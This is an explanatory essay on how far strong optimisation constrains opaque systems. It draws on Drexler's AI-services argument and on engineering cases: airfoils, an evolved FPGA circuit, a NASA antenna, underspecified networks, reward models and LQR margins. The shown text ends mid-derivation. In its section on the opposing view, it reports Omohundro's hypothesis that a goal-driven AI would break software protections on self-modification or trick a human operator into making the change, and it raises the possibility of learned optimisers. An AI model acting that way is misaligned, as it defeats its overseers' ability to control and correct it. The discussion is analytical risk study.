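# How tight optimisation specifications constrain a system whose internals are opaque

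## What is claimed about strong optimisation and opaque systems?

Optimisation is the search for the design that scores best by some measure. Engineers use it to shape wings and tune controllers. Most artificial intelligence is now made this way too, by having a computer repeatedly adjust a neural network until the network does a task well. The finished network often works even though nobody, including the people who trained it, understands how. This raises the question of how much a person can know about such a system from knowing only what its makers optimised it for.

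Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that strong optimisation is itself a strong constraint. For tasks with clear limits, he thinks that the harder developers optimise a system for the task, the less it can do besides. Studies of AI risk had often assumed the opposite, that more "optimisation power" widens a system's abilities and makes it more dangerous. Drexler illustrates his claim with vehicles. A competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers because seats and headroom would add weight and drag, and a bus will never set a land speed record because it cannot do without them.

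### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters. During training, an algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how well it does, and adjusting them slightly to improve the measurement. The quantity that the algorithm raises or lowers is the objective (a reward if higher is better, a loss if lower is). A constraint is a condition that a candidate has to meet whatever its score, such as a maximum weight for a bicycle frame or a time limit on a program's answer. The specification consists of the objective, the constraints and the conditions under which scoring takes place. It includes the scoring conditions because they affect what is optimised. For example, engineers who test a car only on dry roads are optimising it for dry roads.

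In reinforcement learning, a network takes actions, often in a simulated world, and the training algorithm receives a numerical reward for the outcome. Drexler points out that in the standard methods the learning algorithm performs no actions and the trained agent learns nothing by acting. The reward is therefore a quantity in the algorithm, and whether the trained network contains anything like a goal of its own is a separate question.

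A trained network is an opaque system, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings. People with a copy can read every parameter but cannot tell from them what the network is computing. Drexler calls opacity the norm and thinks it unwise to plan on systems being less opaque.

J(s) is the score of a system s, and M is the best score that any available system could reach. For a tolerance ε, the near-optimal set contains every system with J(s) ≥ M − ε. Strong optimisation is a process that gets close to M, so ε is small. A specification is tight if only a small fraction of possible systems satisfy it. Strong optimisation and tight specifications often occur together, but they don't have to, because a vague objective can have a vast number of systems tied for the best score.

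### Drexler's argument and its conditions

Drexler argues in two short chapters that optimising a system for a task directs its resources to that task. An off-task ability, one that the system's objective does not call for, also uses resources, since a network needs parameters to hold it, training time to acquire it and perhaps extra computation on every run. If the score penalises the use of those resources, a system with the off-task ability scores worse than an otherwise equal system without it. Optimisation therefore tends to remove the ability without anyone needing to inspect the system's internals, and stronger optimisation tends to remove more such abilities.

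Drexler argues in words, but a formula shows where the weight rests. Suppose that

J(s) = T(s) − λR(s) − μE(s)

where T is performance on the task, R is the resources the system consumes, E measures unwanted effects outside the task, and λ and μ are weights that the designers choose. Take a system s with an idle ability. Suppose a second system s′ matches it in T and E but lacks the ability, and so saves an amount c of resources. Then J(s′) = J(s) + λc, which means that s falls short of the best possible score by at least λc. Once the optimisation gets closer to the best score than that, s is out.

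This result requires the weight λ to be large enough that λc exceeds the slack the optimisation leaves. If λ is zero, the objective neither rewards nor penalises the ability, so the system may keep or lose it by accident. Drexler notes that the weight on computing costs need not match real prices, so designers can deliberately set it high to shape the system.

The argument also requires that s′ exist, an otherwise identical system that lacks the idle ability and uses fewer resources. If the same machinery serves both the task and the idle ability, removing it lowers T, and the optimisation may well keep it. Translation is an awkward example for Drexler. He says that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, but he argues elsewhere in the same report that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation. Foundation models, which developers train once on broad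 data and then adapt to many tasks, translate well and do many other things.

Drexler expects optimisation to narrow a system when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and when the score penalises both resource use and off-task effects. He does not claim that all optimisation does this. If a delivery-routing program is scored only on today's parcels in one city, nothing that happens next year or abroad can add to its score, so the optimisation does not steer towards such distant effects. The program may still cause them by accident. Only a penalty on them reduces them, and it has to cover the effects that people care about. Drexler considers these bounds and penalties natural for AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, an EA Global talk from the year before (2018), he described AI systems as performing services in bounded time and with bounded resources.

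Drexler also applies the argument to the fear that a system with a poorly defined goal might pursue it through a perverse plan, taking an unexpected route with surprising side effects. He argues that devising such a plan takes information and computation, and that a system has less of both if optimisation has already stripped out what its task does not need. He thinks this would avert some risks that nobody has yet considered.

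The chapter on opacity adds an argument that does not depend on optimisation. Information that never enters a system, in training or in use, will be missing from its outputs. Inference can only partly overcome this limit. For example, nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The limit also applies to each component within the system, which cannot pass on information it lacks, however strangely the components encode their messages to one another.

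Developers can also move an ability out of the opaque part. If a network trains with access to an efficient outside tool, such as a model of physics, then with the right penalty on its use of resources it will not develop its own equivalent, and people can observe its use of the tool. Drexler imagines monitoring such interactions. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

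The argument from missing information is strong when a system's inputs are narrow. A network trained only on chest X-rays will not learn French law. But the argument rules out fairly little for a model whose training data include much of the public internet.

Drexler states his claim with varying strength. He mostly writes that optimisation will "tend to" constrain a system, but he also writes that abilities far from its task will be "reliably absent", and that for any bounded task stronger optimisation means stronger constraints. Neither chapter contains an experiment or a proof, and the argument supports the cautious wording better than the bold wording. Drexler also cautions that he lists possible control measures without asserting that any of them will be necessary or sufficient.

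### Predicting a system from its purpose

The idea that a well-adapted system can be understood from the outside is older than machine learning. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Simon (1996) treats any artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it works. When the two fit, an observer can often predict the artefact's behaviour from its goal and outer environment alone. Similarly, someone who sees a snowy landscape can guess that the animals there are white while knowing very little about their biology. If a company maximises profit, economists can often work out how it will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how anyone inside the company makes decisions.

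Simon also saw that a system's internal properties begin to show when the demands on it exceed what it can do. An electric motor that controls a planing machine reverses when the machine requires it, so watching it under light demands reveals only what the job is. If it has to reverse faster than it can, its electrical and mechanical limits begin to show. A bridge in normal use is a level surface for traffic, and only an overload reveals the properties of its materials. Simon considered the digital computer an extreme case, because its behaviour reveals almost nothing about its hardware while it is operating properly.

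For neural networks, this supports Drexler up to a point, because it explains how people can predict a system's behaviour without examining its internals. But it equally implies that good behaviour under easy conditions is poor evidence about those internals, and that they begin to matter when conditions get hard.

A well-known chess example illustrates the predictive half of the claim. A weak player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster cannot guess Kasparov's next move. If she could, she would play as well as he does. She can still predict with some confidence that the final position will be a win for Kasparov, and this prediction is informative because a vast number of possible final positions would prove it wrong. To make it, she needs to know that he is trying to win and is good enough to do so. Similarly, a passenger with a competent driver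 can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing which turns the driver will take.

This kind of knowledge covers what the process aims at and very little else. For example, knowing that Kasparov is a strong player isn't enough to infer which opening he will choose, unless only one opening wins.

### The opposing view

Many people who study AI risk draw the opposite lesson from strong optimisation. They argue that it turns a small flaw in an objective into an extreme result. On this view, a weak search for a high score usually finds an ordinary solution, which mostly preserves the things that nobody thought to write down. A stronger search reaches less ordinary solutions, and if the objective omits something people care about, a strong enough search will sacrifice it for even a slightly higher score.

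Omohundro (2008) argues that a goal-driven system will go to great lengths for an outcome if the payoff is great enough. For example, a system whose software environment does not allow it to modify its own code would have a motive to break that protection. If it could not do so through software, it would have a motive to persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. Omohundro expects external constraints on self-improvement to end in an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

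The flaw in a specification can be an ordinary one. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report relays the worry that AI services will be better at measurable goals, such as getting clicks on a website, than at vague ones, such as giving the site's users something of real value. A system that maximises clicks may meet its specification perfectly even if it gives users nothing of real value.

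Drexler concedes much of this. He observes that worries about optimisation power usually involve open-ended objectives and weak limits on resources, and one of his examples of a bad use is the open-ended exploitation of internet access to maximise wealth. So the dispute is partly about whether people can in practice write objectives that stay bounded and give weight to the effects that matter.

Drexler and Omohundro also differ over who or what does the optimising. Drexler has in mind developers who optimise a system from outside, as engineers do with a race car, which has no goals of its own. Omohundro has in mind a system that itself pursues a goal. In a later essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler defends this distinction by comparing training with evolution. He argues that self-preservation is basic to animals because evolution required an unbroken chain of survivors, whereas training selects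 parameters that reduce loss on training tasks.

That describes what training selects for, but not the network it produces. A network might do well on its training tasks by searching internally for actions that serve some goal, which would make it a learned optimiser. If one arose, Omohundro's reasoning could apply to it no matter how modest the training objective was.

### Four things a specification might fix

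Some of the disagreement arises because people don't distinguish between four things that a specification might fix. The first is behaviour on the task, where the claim is easiest to defend. If a translation system scores near the best possible on a fair test, its translations are good, at least for texts like those in the test.

A system can also have off-task abilities that it never uses. The same translation system might be able to write malicious code if asked, and its translation scores would not reveal this. Drexler's argument from costs is mainly about such abilities.

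A side effect is a change in the world that the system causes but its task does not require. Removing a system's off-task abilities does not remove its side effects, because many of them come from doing the task itself. For example, a bus that can only carry passengers still wears down the road. Drexler therefore needs a penalty on off-task effects in addition to the penalty on resource use.

Internal structure is the hardest of the four to determine from outside. Drexler holds that even approximate optimisation strongly constrains a system's structure as well as its behaviour, and he notes that full optimisation typically yields a unique maximal value. But a unique best value does not imply a unique best system, and Simon observed that systems with very different internals often reach the same goal. His example is a device that counts to a thousand. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes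 of arc can do this, as can a row of ten electrical switches that represent binary numbers. If the specification requires only correct counting, both meet it perfectly. Requiring a million counts per second would rule out the wheel but would not determine what the switches are made of.

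## How much does an optimised design leave undetermined?

Most engineering specifications are much tighter than the one for Simon's counting device. Working out how much they still leave undetermined requires a way to count the designs that meet them.

### Measuring tightness in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes a way to measure how small a target a mind or other optimisation process hits. He ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, counts those at least as good as the one the process achieved, and divides by the total. A smaller fraction means a smaller target. Because these fractions can be extremely small, he takes the base-two logarithm of one over the fraction, which gives a score in bits. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

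The same calculation measures how tight a specification is, if we count designs that pass instead of outcomes that are good enough. Suppose an engineer can set 20 switches on a device, each either on or off, which gives 2^20 (1,048,576) possible designs. If 2^8 (256) of them meet the specification, then one design in 4,096 passes and the specification supplies 12 bits. Identifying a single design takes 20 bits, so 8 remain undetermined. An outsider who knows only that the device meets its specification can rule out more than 99.9% of the possible designs, but still has 256 left.

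The bits supplied and the bits left free can change independently. If the device gains a 21st switch that makes no difference to the specification, the number of designs doubles and so does the number that pass. The specification still supplies 12 bits, but now 9 are free. If the engineer instead counts another 2^20 designs, all of which fail, the specification supplies 13 bits, although the same 256 designs pass. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure seems to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else, and this example supports the objection. The number of free bits is more useful for predicting an opaque system.

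Counting designs also treats them all as equally likely. Yudkowsky's definition is relative to a prior measure, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, uses a default probability distribution for the same purpose. The choice of default can change the answer a lot. If the engineer's usual way of setting switches produces a passing device half the time, the specification gives only 1 bit to a colleague who knows her habits, compared with 12 to a stranger. Similarly, training algorithms arrive at some of the networks that fit the data much more often than at others. A raw count of the networks that would score well can therefore overstate how uncertain an expert should be about which one training produced.

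Nobody can do this count for a large neural network, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems. Even an exact count would not show which properties are free. The 8 free bits might concern the colour of the casing or what the device does when it overheats.

### Which properties stay loose

A simple formula shows how the freedom is spread over different properties. Suppose a design has properties x₁, x₂ and so on, each measured as a distance from its best value, and that the loss is

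L = ½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λₙxₙ²)

Each λ sets how steeply the loss rises as its property moves away from the best value. (In the formula for Drexler's argument, λ was the weight on resources alone.) Most smooth functions have roughly the same shape as this loss close to a minimum, although the x's may then be combinations of the properties a designer would naturally list.

The best possible loss is zero, so the near-optimal set contains every design with L ≤ ε. To see how far a single property can stray, hold all the others at their best values. The condition becomes ½λx² ≤ ε, which gives

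|x| ≤ √(2ε/λ)

The right-hand side is the half-width of the range within which the property can vary under the tolerance. Its values for three properties with very different weights are as follows.

| Weight λ | Half-width when ε = 0.005 | Half-width when ε = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks both finite half-widths tenfold, which adds about 3.3 bits for each property with nonzero weight. But the second property is still a hundred times looser than the first, and the third, which has no weight, is as unconstrained as before. So in this example, stronger optimisation means stronger constraints only for properties that affect the score.

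Changing the objective can constrain one chosen property as tightly as stronger optimisation does. If the designer adds a penalty term with λ = 1 to the loose property, its total weight rises from 0.01 to 1.01 and its half-width falls from 1 to about 0.1, the same result as the hundredfold tightening. Adding the same term to a property with no weight in the objective also limits it to 0.1, which no amount of tightening could do. This is why Drexler's suggestion of deliberately penalising computation heavily matters so much to his argument. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of circuit design by artificial evolution, describes a working example in which Higuchi and colleagues built pattern classifiers with a bias towards short descriptions, so that the classifiers would cope better with new patterns.

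Adding a cost term can also reduce some of the design's performance on the task. This happens when the term and the task favour different values of the property, because the optimum moves to a compromise between them. In the example, both favour the same value, so the design avoids this loss.

The calculation requires a value for ε, which is often unknown. A developer can see that a network's loss is 0.3 but usually doesn't know whether the lowest achievable loss is 0.29 or 0.1. The half-widths are then unknown too, even for properties with a large weight.

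Yudkowsky points out that it is physically impossible for even a good specification to assign a value to every effect of a design. Forcing a switch from an unknown position into a known one means moving a bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, and the operation is worth doing only because nobody cares about the photon. But designers often find out late that they did care about some of the effects they left out.

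The properties in this example are also independent of one another, so the value of any property left out of the objective is arbitrary. In most real designs, the same part affects several properties, so optimisation can steadily worsen one that the objective leaves out, as it did in a set of experiments on wings.

### Airfoils that work at a few speeds

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used an algorithm to reduce the drag of an airfoil he had designed in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The algorithm could add wave-shaped changes to the airfoil's surface. Each wave was one design variable, and more variables allowed finer changes.

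When Drela fixed only the lift, the algorithm made the airfoil too thin to build. He then fixed the thickness at two places and the angles of the front and rear edges. He also had to fix the pitching moment, the wing's tendency to tip its nose up or down, because the algorithm kept pushing it towards values that would have needed a heavier structure. He arrived at this list after a number of attempts.

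Drela first sought the least drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and airspeed. It is higher in slow flight, so fixing it amounts to fixing a speed. He calculated that optimising with 40 free variables cut drag at that condition by 13%. But the more variables he allowed, the narrower the range of conditions that benefited, until it had shrunk almost to nothing. He judged the "optimised" airfoils worse in practice than the one he had started from.

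The cause was a small bump that the algorithm had added to the wing. Air flowing over this kind of wing separates from the surface for a short distance and then reattaches, which leaves a bubble of slow air that adds drag. The bump filled this bubble. At other speeds the bubble forms elsewhere, and the bump makes the wing perform worse. In slower flight, where the lift coefficient is higher, the bump causes a rapid rise in drag and then a stall.

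Optimising the airfoil for two conditions produced two bumps, and optimising it for six produced six. Drag was low at each of the chosen conditions and higher in between, although the peaks were much smaller with six. Drela comments that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump design. He does not blame the algorithm, which correctly solved the problem he set, but that problem left out some of what he needed from a wing.

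His results also include a property that the objective left almost entirely undetermined. The surfaces had slight irregularities almost everywhere, because flaws that small add virtually no drag and the objective gave no reason to smooth them out. But the objective did determine a good deal of the design, since the airfoils were converging on a single shape away from the bumps.

Drela repeated the exercise with an airfoil near the speed of sound, where shock waves cause much of the drag. Optimising it at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) cut the drag coefficient at that speed by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, but drag increased considerably at lower speeds. An airfoil he optimised at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 looked like an attractive improvement over the original, although it still had a slight bump for each of those speeds.

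Drela hypothesised from these cases that the number of conditions in the score has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables allow changes on a finer scale, and the conditions must be more closely spaced to stop such changes from improving the score. The designer could instead allow fewer variables or restrict the surface's curvature. Either option takes less computation, but the designer may not know which restriction is right and may rule out a better design by imposing one.

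Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the hypothesis into a theorem for NASA. Let f(D, M) be the drag of design D at speed M, and suppose the objective adds up the drag at r chosen speeds using fixed positive weights w. At an optimum the weighted gradients cancel:

w₁∇f(D, M₁) + … + wᵣ∇f(D, Mᵣ) = 0

Each gradient ∇f describes how drag at one speed responds to small changes in the m design variables. Since the gradients cancel, they span at most r − 1 independent directions. If r is no larger than m, at least one direction of design change is perpendicular to all of them. A step of size t in that direction changes drag at the chosen speeds only in proportion to t², but at some other speed drag can fall in proportion to t. With t = 0.01, drag can fall by something on the order of 0.01 at that other speed,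 while any increases at the chosen speeds are on the order of 0.0001.

Almost any aircraft designer would accept that trade, but its benefit does not count towards the objective. Li and colleagues conclude that, with fixed weights, a designer with m design variables needs at least m + 1 speeds to avoid tuning the airfoil to the chosen speeds. An airfoil optimised with 20 variables at 4 speeds can still be changed in at least 17 independent directions without affecting the drag at any of those speeds, to first order.

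The theorem shows that there is room for improvement at other speeds, but not how much. Li and colleagues tested this case with 20 variables and 4 speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8, starting from a standard airfoil, NACA-0012. The optimised airfoil had the expected troughs in drag at the four chosen speeds. But its drag was also lower than the original's at all 24 speeds they checked across the range, by at least 46.2% at each speed and about 81% on average.

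This result is much better than Drela's, probably in part because Drela began with an airfoil he had already refined by hand for its job, so it had more performance to lose. NACA-0012 is a general-purpose shape with a great deal of drag to remove at these speeds. Li and colleagues also used an airflow model that leaves out viscosity, and they warn that their airfoils may be somewhat unrealistic.

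The drag curve had no troughs after 25 of roughly 33 optimisation steps, so the later steps produced them. Stopping early would have given a slightly worse score and a smoother design.

Designers can also tighten the scoring conditions without testing more speeds at each step. One method that Li and colleagues tried, which Huyse had developed with a colleague, shifts the four speeds at random from one step to the next, so a bump that helps at one exact speed no longer gives an advantage. This removed the troughs and lowered drag by at least 49.6% at every speed checked. Li and colleagues' own method keeps adjusting the weights so that drag falls at all four speeds together. It also avoided the troughs and gave a smooth airfoil, but one with consistently more drag than the fixed-weight design.

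A single extra condition is sometimes enough to rule out an unwanted result. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes minimising drag at one speed while capping it at another. The resulting airfoils had low drag at the design speed without the usual increase at lower speeds. One added condition was enough because the designers already knew where drag would otherwise increase.

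The m + 1 rule does not apply directly to neural networks. Many networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new examples, because training tends to reach some of the solutions that fit the data and not others. But the theorem does explain why even a long list of tests can be short relative to the number of ways a system can vary.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

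The airfoils had strange shapes, but Drela could look at a bump and work out what it was for. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a design that was hard to explain in this way. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can change by rewriting its memory. The chip had 4,096 cells, each of which could do a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of these cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

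The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the tones, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people told him it could not be done. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the cycles the circuit had to distinguish.

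He began with 50 random configurations. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The experiment ran for two to three weeks.

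None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100 it held a nearly steady voltage for one of the tones, and by 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as his final design.

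During the run, the output voltages for the low and high tones swapped. The score did not change, because it depended only on the size of the difference between them. The score therefore left one bit free, which was the choice of which tone got the higher voltage. Thompson had left it free on purpose, reasoning that a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program force cells to constant values and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet forcing them made the circuit worse, severely so in one case. Thompson suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. His score depended only on the output voltage, not on how the cells influenced it.

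The score did not penalise using cells, so the objective did not explain why so few of them affected the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suspected that the breeding process favoured circuits that depend on fewer cells, because a random change is less likely to hit a cell that matters, and lines of circuits that survive such changes tend to persist. If he was right, the optimisation process added a constraint that nobody had written into the objective. This is somewhat encouraging for Drexler, but it also means that people who know only the objective don't know everything that shaped the system.

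Thompson then tested the circuit with new tones and at new temperatures. It handled the new tones sensibly, giving one steady output for frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and the other for those below about 1.6 kHz. It also worked perfectly within the temperature range of the original run, roughly 31°C give or take 5 degrees. But when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit could time a signal only against the electrical behaviour of its own components, which varies with temperature.

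Moving the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuits in the population were by then closely related, and small differences that had brought no great advantage in the old corner determined which ones could be moved without losing much performance.

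Later probing did not explain how the circuit retains the length of a pulse. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit settles into a fixed state and apparently does nothing. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate components reproduced this behaviour. The unconnected cells were easier to explain, since they sit beside the paths of timing-critical signals and seem to alter the delays slightly.

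Thompson's circuit met its specification, which covered one task on one corner of one chip at around one temperature. Gordon and Bentley observe that evolution needs freedom to design, so it is best to judge a circuit by what it does rather than how it does it. A human engineer would have followed the rules of digital logic, which would have excluded most of the odd physical effects in advance. When evolution works without those rules, the scoring conditions have to exclude these effects instead.

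Thompson proposed to fix this by adding test conditions. He planned to load each candidate onto about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, hold the chips at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage, and score the candidate's performance across all of them. Testing the chips in parallel would take no extra time. He admitted that success was uncertain, because no experiment could include every combination of conditions. But he hoped that a circuit that relied on general properties of the chips would be easier to evolve than one that relied on the quirks of all ten. He later evolved circuits for the same task on several chips at different temperatures. Far fewer circuits could pass under these conditions, but he obtained designs that worked across them.

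### An antenna scored on its conditions of use

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, used antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm, and they had to work the first time. The antennas look like bent paper clips, and no engineer would have drawn them by hand. Hornby, Globus, Linden and colleagues (2006) describe the design process in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*. The mission needed an antenna that would send and receive at two particular frequencies, give enough signal strength over a stated range of angles, suit the satellite's electronics, and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres across. Antenna simulation software scored each candidate design directly on the electrical requirements.

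The team also guarded against the kind of problem Thompson ran into. Wire can't be bent to exactly the right angle, so they evaluated each design several times with small random errors in its shape and kept the worst score, which penalised shapes that worked only if the wire was perfect. They found that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

The specification still left a lot open. Two versions of the algorithm produced antennas that looked nothing alike, one with four arms and one with a single arm, and both met the requirements. The difference didn't matter because the satellite depended on the signal, not the shape of the wire. When mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, signal strength became important at a different range of angles. The old design had not got any worse, but the requirements had changed, so the team evolved a new antenna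 within about a month.

Engineers understand radio well enough to list the few conditions that affect an antenna, but many systems lack this advantage. Thompson did not know beforehand that his circuit would come to depend on cells it was not connected to. No one can write down all the relevant conditions for a system that deals with human language or unfamiliar roads.

### Models with the same score

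Statisticians had noticed the same freedom in models fitted to data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Suppose a researcher wants to predict an illness from the best 5 of 30 measurements per patient. Breiman observed that many of the 142,506 possible choices usually come within 1% of the lowest error, and each implies that different measurements matter. He also once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

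Researchers now call the set of near-optimal models a Rashomon set. These models have nearly the same average error, but their predictions for individual patients can differ, and can differ much more for patients unlike those in the data.

D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people grows approximately as

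I(t) = I₀e^((β − γ)t)

Early case counts therefore show the difference between β and γ and almost nothing else. Suppose one disease has β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 per day, and another has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. Cases double every three and a half days in both, so a model of either would fit the early data equally well. But if nothing interrupts the epidemics, the first eventually infects about 68% of the population and the second about 94%. About 9% of people are infected at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second, which could determine whether the hospital system is strained or collapses.

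This is like the quadratic example, except that the weights apply to combinations of properties instead of single ones. In the early data, β − γ has a large weight and β + γ has almost none. Collecting more early cases would tighten the estimate of the difference but not of the sum. A separate study of how long patients stay infectious would measure γ directly, and combining γ with the difference would give the sum.

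D'Amour and his colleagues then looked for the same effect in trained networks. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters, among other things. On ordinary test photographs, all of them were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation between copies of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 points.

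The copies' scores on ordinary photographs are so close that a developer has little basis for choosing the one that will handle pixelation best. Which copy does best depends partly on the seed, a setting that developers normally treat as irrelevant. Classifiers first trained on a much larger collection of images did far better on corrupted photographs, but their copies still differed from one another more on those photographs than on ordinary ones.

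These are old networks, and a spread of a couple of points is modest when the average accuracy is so poor. It is more worrying that the standard method of testing could not have detected the difference. Developers normally test a network on data they set aside from training. However much they set aside, it resembles the training data, so the test measures the same properties that training has already optimised. A separate test on pixelated images would have distinguished the copies, but only if someone had thought to check for pixelation.

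More recent work has found a similar gap in the scores that developers use to train language models. A reward model is a network that grades a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to earn higher grades. They commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) shows that equally accurate reward models can differ greatly in how well they train a language model. Accuracy depends on the order of the grades, not on how far apart they are. A reward model might rank every pair of answers correctly and still give almost identical grades to all the answers that a particular language model is likely to produce, with large differences only among answers that the model almost never gives. Training that language model is then extremely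 slow.

The authors prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can for this reason do worse than a less accurate one whose grades are more spread out. They also find that a reward model that works well for training one language model can work badly for another, because the two tend to produce different answers. Making the accuracy test stricter would not help, since even a perfect score does not determine the size of the gaps between grades. Developers would also need to measure the spread of the grades on answers from the language model they intend to train.

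## What does optimality guarantee about a controller nobody has looked inside?

Drela's wings got worse at every speed his objective left out. In one case from control engineering, by contrast, a controller that is optimal for a simple objective always has a valuable property that the objective does not include. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and engineers have worked out in detail what happens when those conditions fail.

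### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures a system, which engineers call the plant, and adjusts an input in response. Cruise control, for example, opens the throttle when a car slows down on a hill. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, lists stabilising aircraft among the uses of feedback, but warns that feedback can also cause instability. If a shower responds slowly to the tap, for instance, someone who keeps turning the tap too far will make the water swing between scalding and freezing.

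Engineers design controllers using a mathematical model of the plant, and the model is never exactly right. A stability margin measures how far the real plant can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. The gain margin covers errors in the strength of the plant's response, as when a control surface turns an aircraft more or less sharply than the model predicts. The phase margin covers errors in lag, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of oscillation. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the usual requirements for flight control as 6 decibels of gain margin (a factor of about two in either direction) and 45 degrees of phase margin.

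### A margin that nobody asked for

The linear-quadratic regulator is the optimal controller for a plant with linear equations and a cost made of squared terms. A plant with a single variable is enough to show how it works. Let x be the distance from balance and u the controller's push, and suppose that

x′ = x + u

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Without control, any small imbalance grows as e^t. The cost is the total of 3x² + u² over all future time, so it penalises both imbalance and effort.

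Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the imbalance, with u = −kx. If k is greater than 1, the imbalance shrinks, and the total cost starting from x = 1 is

(3 + k²) / (2(k − 1))

This is lowest at k = 3, and no other controller, however complicated, does better. The controlled system then follows x′ = −2x, so the imbalance decays as e^(−2t). Engineers say the closed loop has a pole at −2. A pole with a negative real part means decay, and one with a positive real part means growth.

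If the real plant responds m times as strongly to the push as the model predicts, the equation becomes x′ = (1 − 3m)x, which is stable for every m above one third. The system would still return to balance if the actuator lost 60% of its strength or were a hundred times too strong, even though the cost function contains no term for errors in the model.

The same controller can also cope with lag. Engineers analyse lag by following a sine wave of frequency ω once around the loop. The complex number L(jω) gives the change in the wave's size and timing, and here L(jω) = 3/(jω − 1). If L equals −1 at some frequency, a wave at that frequency sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. The distance between L and −1 therefore measures safety. In this example,

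|1 + L(jω)|² = (ω² + 4) / (ω² + 1)

which is greater than 1 at every frequency.

Keeping L at least 1 away from −1 guarantees both margins. If the plant responds m times as strongly as modelled, L is multiplied by m, and the loop reaches the edge of instability only if L = −1/m at some frequency. For any m above one half, −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot equal it. Similarly, when L has size 1, the angle between L and −1 is at least 60 degrees. In this example the phase margin is about 70 degrees, enough to allow a delay of 0.43 time units.

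These margins do not depend on the number 3 in the cost. If the designer replaces it with any positive weight q, the optimal k is 1 + √(1 + q) and

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + q / (ω² + 1)

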